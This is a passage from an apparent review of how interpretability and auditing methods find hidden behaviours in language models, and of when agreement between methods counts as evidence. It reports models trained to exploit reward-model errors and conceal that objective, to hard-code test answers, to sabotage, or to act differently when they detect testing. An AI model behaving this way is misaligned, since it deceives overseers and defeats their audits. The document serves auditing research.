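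Extending such proofs to large models will be difficult. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Running every input gave an accuracy of 99.9%, and a proof that treated the network's pathways separately guaranteed 95.3% with about four million times less computation. Proofs shorter than that one guaranteed about 70% or less. The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. A proof must cover the case where the noise in different components combines in the most harmful way, so the possible error grows quickly even if the actual error is small. Hadad and colleagues' circuit searches, which offer a different kind of guarantee, are also hard to extend to large models because they depend on verification tools that cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

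### Comparing networks without stating their algorithm

For about half of the group networks, nobody had an explanation good enough to prove anything. Researchers might still want to know whether two such networks work in the same way, and Sun and Toneva propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

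To compare networks A and B, the test first makes variants of each by changing components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then asks whether A's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of B, and does the same for B. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be close to a coin toss. If s is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant in n rounds of two comparisons, then

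congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Networks that share an interpretation should have a congruity close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

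They then applied it to the task of choosing between two names. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear.

If the test is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way. But to make the variants, they must already know which components don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva identified these components from published circuits, so an error in those circuits could affect the comparison.

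## Searching for planted behaviours with several tools

Nobody knew in advance how the group networks worked, so researchers couldn't check the competing accounts against a known answer. With language models, they can create a known answer by training a model to behave oddly. Researchers call such a model a model organism, and they can score a set of methods by whether it leads other people to the planted behaviour.

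Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what the model does, and sometimes why, but not which components produce it. Finding a planted behaviour is therefore a weaker result than finding a faithful circuit.

### A model with a hidden objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by imitating human judgement. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate even when it is inappropriate. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents claiming that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

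The model also began to exploit the other five errors and new ones that appeared only in a news article in the prompt. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not do this. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general objective to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. One of its habits was to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

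| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Conversation, SAE features and prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Prefilled replies and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not discovered | 14+ | 70+ |

To prefill a reply, an auditor writes its opening words and lets the model continue.

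The first three teams succeeded by finding the planted documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in their sample of general training data. They could then easily find more errors by searching the data or asking the model to list them. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly.

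Team 4 also had different members and no access to the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. But Team 3 never used its access to the weights, which suggests that the data mattered more than access to the weights.

### One team's chain of evidence

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. It then found an SAE feature that was active during these abrupt changes of subject, and looked at other features with similar directions. One of these was active on text in brackets. Some of the training examples that activated it most contained hidden-scratchpad tags that the organisers had mistakenly left in 44 of about 70,000 examples.

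The team prefilled replies with such a tag, which confirmed several of the habits and revealed new ones. It then wrote a prompt that listed the habits and checked which features were active. The eighth most active feature was for reward-model errors, and the training texts that activated it included the planted documents.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the SAE having found the network's real units. Many features change with the SAE's random seed, but here a feature only had to point to something the team could check in another way. The team used prefilled replies to test the list of habits and the documents to test the suspected cause. They were lucky to have the leftover tags, though Marks and colleagues think other tags would have worked too. Their account leaves out dead ends, such as the time two teams spent investigating why the model gave the year as 2025.

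Team 3 found a planted document by accident. Its prefilled replies had mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and the team was about to search the data for these terms. Before doing so, it searched for a fictional name from another training example, which also appeared in the planted document because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

### Whether the auditors needed an SAE

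Team 1's quick success looks like strong evidence for SAEs. Its only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, then inspected almost 200 active features before finding one for reward-model errors.

But Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. The search used a small language model separate from the one under investigation, and it ranked a planted document 20th. The SAE may therefore also have succeeded just by matching related texts.

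The SAE did better when the input showed a habit without describing it, as in a conversation where the model puts chocolate in an unsuitable recipe. Semantic search usually failed on such inputs, but features for reward-model errors were often still active. Two of these features were active where the assistant's reply begins in over 90% of ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the SAE revealed something about the model itself, although the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

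Steering with features for reward-model errors had a large effect on the habits, but strengthening the features made some habits less likely. The researchers could not explain why.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Four human teams are too few to compare methods, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator and 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each target has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

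The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a high score doesn't mean the investigator could tell which guess was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

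Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the model. The agent can prefill a reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a text outside the chat format. In the enhanced versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text continuation with varied prompts | 58.0% |
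| User messages with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The gain came from the number and variety of prompts, as the new way to sample text did not help by itself, and it was mostly on models trained on documents. Text continuation with varied prompts succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of these models. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Much of the difference is probably because continuing raw text resembles training on documents.

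The five internal methods were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the internal methods helped only with the easiest group of targets.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Effect of an internal method |
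|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

These averages understate the best internal methods because they include honesty steering, which made results worse on every kind of target. SAEs helped a great deal in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered in only 1 of 16 runs that a document-trained model was biased against AI regulation. SAE features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But activation oracles reached 14, and two of the tools with varied prompts reached 15 without using the model's internals.

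For the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. One commenter on the *AuditBench* post thought researchers had tried few of the possible internal methods, but still considered the results a reason to expect less from new ones.

### Correct evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without the agent, partly by asking a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the tools' outputs were evidence of it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the agent's investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest several causes.

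The agent never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained models, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that this tool reliably exposed with varied prompts.

Other tools distracted the agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

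The agent could also see the right evidence and miss its meaning. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about coding and puzzles. A judge who knows the answer will recognise such a feature as a clue, but deducing the behaviour from it is much harder.

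Adding a method can therefore make some behaviours harder to find when the investigator's attention is limited. Adding Petri raised the number of runs that detected undue deference to users from 17 of 64 to 41, but lowered the number that detected a bias about animal welfare from 60 to 37. One could instead give each tool to a separate investigator and pool their guesses. If an investigator with Petri and one without it succeeded independently, at least one of them would find the deference 74% of the time and the animal welfare bias 97% of the time. This would take twice the work and leave twenty guesses to check instead of ten.

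AuditBench did not test such pooling, nor did it test giving one agent several special tools. Its results are a reason not to assume that more tools are better, but they don't measure how well a planned combination would work. Team 2 in the auditing game used each method to follow up a specific lead from the previous one, which is different from giving an agent an extra source of output.

### Later results on the same benchmark

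Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in several hundred models, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these models correctly describe its own planted behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. They compare this with 53% for the next best tool, but text continuation scores 58.0% in the revised AuditBench figures, so the adapter has almost no lead.

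The adapter also describes behaviours that a model does not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that were not trained to do so. When Shenoy and colleagues added many harmless models to the adapter's training, the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The adapter's reports therefore partly reflect its training.

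They also tried the adapter on a public version of the auditing-game model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 habits in answers to 100 general questions, compared with 2 for the model alone. It never revealed that the model was trying to please reward models, so an auditor with only these answers would know some of the habits but not what connects them.

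*WaXup* (2026) extends this approach by averaging the weights of two models with different planted behaviours and training the adapter to describe both. This allowed longer training without overfitting and increased the rate of correct descriptions on the Qwen versions of the AuditBench models.

Other researchers compare the target with the model from which it was made. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one method that looks at the weights and one that looks at outputs. The first takes the change in a weight matrix and splits it into simple parts,

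W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where u and v are directions and σ₁ is the largest strength. It then keeps only the first part, on the assumption that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. On document-trained models this was substantially better than earlier methods, but on models trained on conversations it stayed near the baseline.

The output method exaggerates the differences between the two models' scores for each possible next word. This exposes words that training made more likely but that the model still rarely writes. Here too, a method that doesn't look inside the network performed as well as an internal one, the weight method. The output method also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to be safe as the reference.

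### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A planted behaviour can be a poor test if the model barely shows it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviours more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and exceed the original model's rate by more than 20 percentage points. Seven passed, and an audit of one of the other six may fail because there is little to find.

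Planting can also leave clues that a natural behaviour would not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs could expose planted facts, because the training documents tended to present those facts as surprising. In the auditing game, the documents stated the hidden objective outright, whereas a natural objective might emerge from many examples that never mention it.

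Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They trained small language models to show three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military, and planted each behaviour in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, since a more frequent behaviour might be easier to find.

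Internal methods still gave very different results depending on how the model was trained. The most realistic approach, which mixed the examples into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a narrow stage afterwards, often made the behaviour harder to find. Diluting the examples with unrelated data had no consistent effect. The order of the training data barely mattered, which suggests that the differences come from the methods rather than chance, though the researchers tested this for only one behaviour.

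Training new models on the outputs of models that already had a behaviour was easier and had an even larger effect. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. The original training texts may have been stylistically unnatural and left a trace in the activations, which the new models may have lacked because they learned from more ordinary text. If so, internal methods succeed on planted behaviours partly because they detect traces of how the behaviours were planted.

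These models had about a billion parameters, and even the realistic versions had planted behaviours. Training a model to hide its behaviour may also make it harder to audit than a natural model. So success rates on planted behaviours could overestimate or underestimate success rates on natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a test model should keep its general abilities and its activations on ordinary prompts should look normal.

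### Internal evidence in a system card

Developers also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. To check that its procedure for such audits works, Anthropic tested it on models with known behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. Including harmless models made the test better because it could also reveal false alarms. However, the test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

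In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting on the model's abilities and risks. The card's behavioural tests were mostly reassuring. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment assessment, the model left out important information and misdescribed its own actions much less often than earlier models did.

The internal evidence was more worrying. When the model broke rules, researchers using an SAE regularly found active features for rule violation, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also sometimes considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. Suppressing its internal representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models.

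Given these findings, harmless written reasoning does not show that nothing else influenced an action, and good behaviour in a test may depend partly on the model detecting the test. The overall assessment was that the model had no coherent harmful goals, but that the remaining risks were not negligible. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its greatly increased capabilities, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The internal evidence does not seem to have determined that decision.

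The feature labels may be misleading. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same outside summary, lists features called "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such a feature might be active because the model encodes that an action breaks a rule, not because it intends to hide the action. Suppressing a representation is a stronger test because it changes what the model does. But Mueller and colleagues found that steering one concept usually changes others, so some of the extra deception could be a side effect.

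Separate evidence suggests that models encode whether they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that translates activations into an English description and reconstructs the activations from it. Researchers used the descriptions to measure models' awareness of being tested. The measure differed as expected between tests and real use. It also changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from this awareness and when they made test prompts more realistic. Some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use, although the English description of that state could still be wrong.

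## When agreement between methods is evidence

Several kinds of evidence suggest that language models encode whether they are being tested. How much this agreement supports the claim depends on how likely the methods were to agree if the claim were false. In the dispute over group operations, each side also had several lines of evidence, but most of that evidence was compatible with the rival account.

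### Robust results

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. Checking for robustness takes four steps:

1. Use several independent procedures.
2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Find out which conditions this depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it fails.

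His reason for doing this comes from reliability engineering. If an argument has m steps and each fails with probability p, the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks as the argument gets longer. If a conclusion instead has m independent routes, each failing with probability p, and needs only one to succeed, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ. When p is 0.3, a single route fails 30% of the time, but three routes all fail only 2.7% of the time.

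The formula holds only if the failures are independent, and Wimsatt warns that even the best investigators can miss a dependence for a long time. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. In 1978 Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it rarely matters. His own experiments on flour beetles showed a strong effect. The models mostly made different simplifications, but every model made at least three of the same five false assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, so using models from independent researchers did not ensure that the errors were independent.

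### How much a second positive result adds

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a layer encodes whether a statement is true. Any method for testing this gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one positive result, the probability of the claim is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40.

How much a second positive result supports a claim depends on how the two methods are related. They are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's.

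| Second method | Chance of a second positive if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Repeats the first half the time | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Always repeats the first | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

A second method that repeats the first one's result half the time raises the probability only a third as much as an independent method would. But a negative second result lowers the probability to 0.16 with either kind of method, because a method that disagrees can't have been repeating the first on that occasion.

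Even after two independent positive results, there is a 36% chance that the claim is false. This is consistent with Wimsatt's formula, which gives a 9% chance that both methods return a positive result if the claim is false. The 36% is higher because it also reflects the researcher's initial belief that the claim was probably false.

### When repeating a test is better than using a new one

A new instrument isn't always the better choice. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), imagine an instrument that is perfectly reliable with probability r and otherwise useless. A useless instrument ignores the facts and gives a positive result with probability a. A second positive result from the same instrument makes it less likely that the instrument is useless, and this can help the hypothesis more than a result from a new instrument would. It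 does so when

(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½,

which means that the instrument is probably useless but would then rarely give positive results.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to assuming that a faulty instrument gives random results. It may instead be consistently biased, and an instrument biased towards positive results will give a positive result every time. The table compares the two assumptions for a hypothesis that the instruments test directly and that has a prior probability of 0.2.

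| Evidence | r = 0.2, a = 0.1 | r = 0.5, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| A second from a new instrument | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| A second from the same instrument, if useless ones are random | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| A second from the same instrument, if useless ones are biased | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Most interpretability methods are closer to the biased case. A probe retrained on the same activations will make much the same mistakes. SAEs are in between, because changing the random seed changes part of the dictionary, but some errors recur in every run.

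Bovens and Hartmann also found that confidence in a hypothesis can fall when the same instrument confirms a second prediction of the hypothesis. If we doubted the instrument to begin with, and useless instruments often give positive results, repeated positive results suggest that it gives them whatever the facts are. We should be similarly suspicious of a labelling method that finds a sensible meaning for every feature. They recommend calibrating the instrument, for example by testing a method of dating archaeological finds on objects with the date carved into them. In interpretability, methods can be calibrated on random networks and planted behaviours.

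These results count against the general thesis that more varied evidence always confirms more. Claveau and Grenier prove in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that when instruments are biased, two fully independent ones always confirm more than one used twice. But testing two different consequences of a hypothesis is not always better than testing one twice, even when the instruments are probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

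### Different methods with a shared assumption

Two methods can look very different and still fail in the same cases. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish relying on different materials, assumptions or theories from being probabilistically independent. The calculation above requires probabilistic independence because it multiplies the probabilities.

Mesosomes illustrate the difference. Biologists in the 1950s and 1960s thought they were structures inside bacteria. Researchers had seen them with both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. Most scientists later concluded that preparing the samples had created them. The evidence had seemed varied, but it relied on a shared preparation technique.

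Methods that share a weakness can still reach a true conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six used the same purified samples, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein. DNA was the right answer, but the critics were right that six tests of the same samples are weaker evidence than six independent tests. A shared assumption is harmless only if it is well established, as the theory of optics is for microscopes.

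Probabilistic independence can also fail when the methods share nothing. Suppose half of the suspects in a murder come from one town. Of these, 60% have blond hair, 60% have type A blood and 20% have both. Among the other suspects, all three figures are 40%. A blond hair left by the murderer raises the probability that the murderer came from the town from 50% to 60%, and so does type A blood. Finding both lowers it to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common.

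### What probes, SAEs and steering have in common

Suppose a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, an SAE has a feature labelled "refusal", and adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse. If the researchers used the same prompts for all three methods, and the model refused all the harmful requests and no others, these findings may not be independent, because all three methods may have found a direction for harmful topics. The last row of the probability table would then describe the evidence better than the first.

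| What the methods share | How they could all be wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | The concept always occurs together with another one | Texts that contain only one of the two |
| Prompt format | The direction works only in one setting, such as chat | The same tests on another format |
| Linearity | Each method returns a direction even if the network encodes the concept in another way | A test that doesn't assume a direction, such as patching the whole layer |

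Work by Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, shows the risk from prompt format. A refusal feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also note that an SAE's concepts depend on its training text, and that the same steering intervention can work on some inputs and fail on others.

Some methods agree partly because they share a calculation. Researchers often steer with the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, and a probe calculated from a formula starts with the same difference. If the refusals in the sample happen to be unusually formal, both directions will shift towards formality. A close match is not automatic, since probing and steering work best with different directions for some concepts, but it is weaker evidence than a match between directions calculated from separate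 texts.

Probing and steering have some different weaknesses, and patching an entire component can expose both unused information and dormant pathways. Researchers choosing a second method should therefore ask which mistake the first is most likely to have made, and whether the second would give a different result in that case.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Agreement is easiest to measure for input attribution, because every method returns a score for each part of the input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

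Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and compared six methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the output among the features according to what each adds to different combinations of the others. The other four methods, which use gradients, are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

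On a network that predicted a criminal risk score from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

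On the tabular data, two pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input, which multiplies gradients by feature values, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies them by the features' distance from a baseline. The methods in each pair probably agree because their formulas are similar, so their agreement provides little evidence about the network.

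Some agreement also arises by chance. One measure was the share of top-five features that two methods had in common. With only seven features, two random top fives overlap by 71% on average and always by at least 60%. A high overlap therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the overlap between random rankings.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. But the methods may not actually conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs. A feature that matters relative to one baseline may seem irrelevant relative to another, as *Toward Understanding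 the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out.

### Methods that agree exactly and still mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution methods can agree perfectly without answering the user's question. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the baseline.
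- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them. To see the problem, suppose three lenders' models estimate an applicant's chance of repaying a loan from income alone, measured in thousands. The applicant earns 50, and the baseline income is 20.

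| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (baseline) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score for income | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every complete method must give a score equal to the output at 50 minus the output at 20, which is zero for all three models. But earning more would make no difference under model A, help under model B and hurt under model C. An applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether a higher income would help, however many of these methods agree on it.

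The theorem generalises this. For almost any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, provided that the class of models is flexible enough and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Neural networks usually meet the first condition. A user who relies only on the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss. In symbols,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

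where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the model does and doesn't have the behaviour in question. A coin toss gets 50% on both, which already meets this limit.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at both. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

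Even given the theorem, the scores correctly divide up the difference from the baseline. What would happen if the input changed slightly is a different question, and for that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In the loan example, comparing the outputs at 50 and 60 is enough to tell the three models apart.

### What averaging removes

If methods disagree, an obvious response is to average their scores. Suppose each method's score equals the true value plus a bias b that all the methods share and a random error of its own, with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of K methods is then

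b² + σ²/K.

For a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16, this gives the following errors.

| Methods averaged | From shared bias | From independent errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Adding more methods never brings the total below 0.09. The same result holds for other kinds of ensemble, and *Incomplete Data, Complete Dynamics* (2025) derives a version for diffusion models. We also can't detect the bias from how much the methods differ. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) makes this point about models that predict the energy of groups of atoms, where the spread of an ensemble doesn't include any bias its members share.

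*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) shows that the squared error of the methods' average score is never larger than their mean squared error. Suppose the true score is 10 and two methods give 10 and 14. Their squared errors are 0 and 16, with a mean of 8, while their average score of 12 has a squared error of 4, which is still worse than the first method's 0. The improvement of 4 over the mean error equals the methods' mean squared distance from their average, so averaging gains nothing when the methods all agree. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) uses a similar relationship to choose weights for the methods.

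*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) combined ten attribution methods that rank patches of an image. It tested each ranking by masking the top patches and scoring the effect on the classifier, where a lower score is better. For one network on ImageNet photographs, the best single method scored 0.34 and simple averaging scored 0.37. Four voting rules scored between 0.35 and 0.39 when they combined all ten methods. They beat the best single method, scoring between 0.30 and 0.32, when they combined only a top group of methods whose rankings scattered around the group's own ranking in the way the rules assume.

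These gains did not extend to every measure. On ImageNet, even the filtered votes did worse than the best single method when scored by how often masking changed the network's prediction. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the filter compares each method with the group's ranking. This means it can keep methods that share a bias.

Xu and colleagues report that independence mattered little, since training the models on separate data gave no meaningful improvement over training them on the same data. They varied only the data and the models, not the attribution methods, so any bias from the methods would have remained. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the formula.

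Other schemes weight the scores. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) penalises features when methods disagree about whether they raise or lower the prediction. *WISCA* (2025) gives more weight to explanations of predictions that were close to the correct value. This is questionable if the aim is faithfulness, since an explanation can accurately describe why a model made a mistake.

An average of several explanations can describe something that no method found. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) gives an example in which one method scores two features (−1, 0) and another scores them (0, 1). Each method gives a nonzero score to only one feature, but the average, (−0.5, 0.5), does so for both. If the two explanations conflict, neither supports the average. Pooling SAE features avoids this particular problem because researchers select directions that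 recur instead of averaging different ones.

### Agreement as a quality score

Some researchers use agreement to grade explanations. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which explains models of brain recordings, averages the rank correlation over all pairs of methods and treats a high value as a sign of robustness. The argument for this is that a result found by several methods is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. *XALIGN* (2026) makes this argument about models of credit risk, but acknowledges that agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct. Analysts can compute the score without knowing the correct explanation, and can use low values to decide where to look more closely.

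Similar methods inflate the agreement score. Suppose two near-identical methods have a correlation of 0.95, and a third has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them. The average pairwise correlation is 0.45. Adding another near-copy of the first two raises it to 0.58, although the copy adds no new information about the model.

Methods can also agree on the wrong features. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that many methods and models may give high scores to steady background noise. It adds that existing measures of agreement do not test whether the agreement exceeds chance. An overview of evaluation metrics by DFKI, a German AI research centre, relays a warning that checking one explanation method against another may spread biases they share.

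Evidence that such a score works often concerns the stability of explanations rather than their accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measures how far four models agree about the features behind a prediction, then checks whether a fifth agrees with them. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when agreement among the four was high, and 34.1% of the time when it was low. The score therefore predicts well whether another model will give a similar explanation, but all five explanations could share an error that comes from how the researchers attribute importance.

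Low agreement between methods meant to measure the same thing is a useful warning. High agreement is much weaker evidence unless researchers know why the methods would have disagreed if the explanation were false.

### Methods, seeds, datasets and models

Researchers describe results as consistent for several different reasons, and each kind of consistency excludes a different error.

| What the researchers vary | What agreement makes less likely | What could still be wrong |
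|---|---|---|
| Method | An artefact of one technique | An assumption the methods share |
| Method's random seed | An accident of its starting values | An error that its training objective always rewards |
| Dataset | A coincidence in one set of inputs | An artefact that the method produces on any input |
| Model | A peculiarity of one trained network | A bias in the method, or in data that all the models share |

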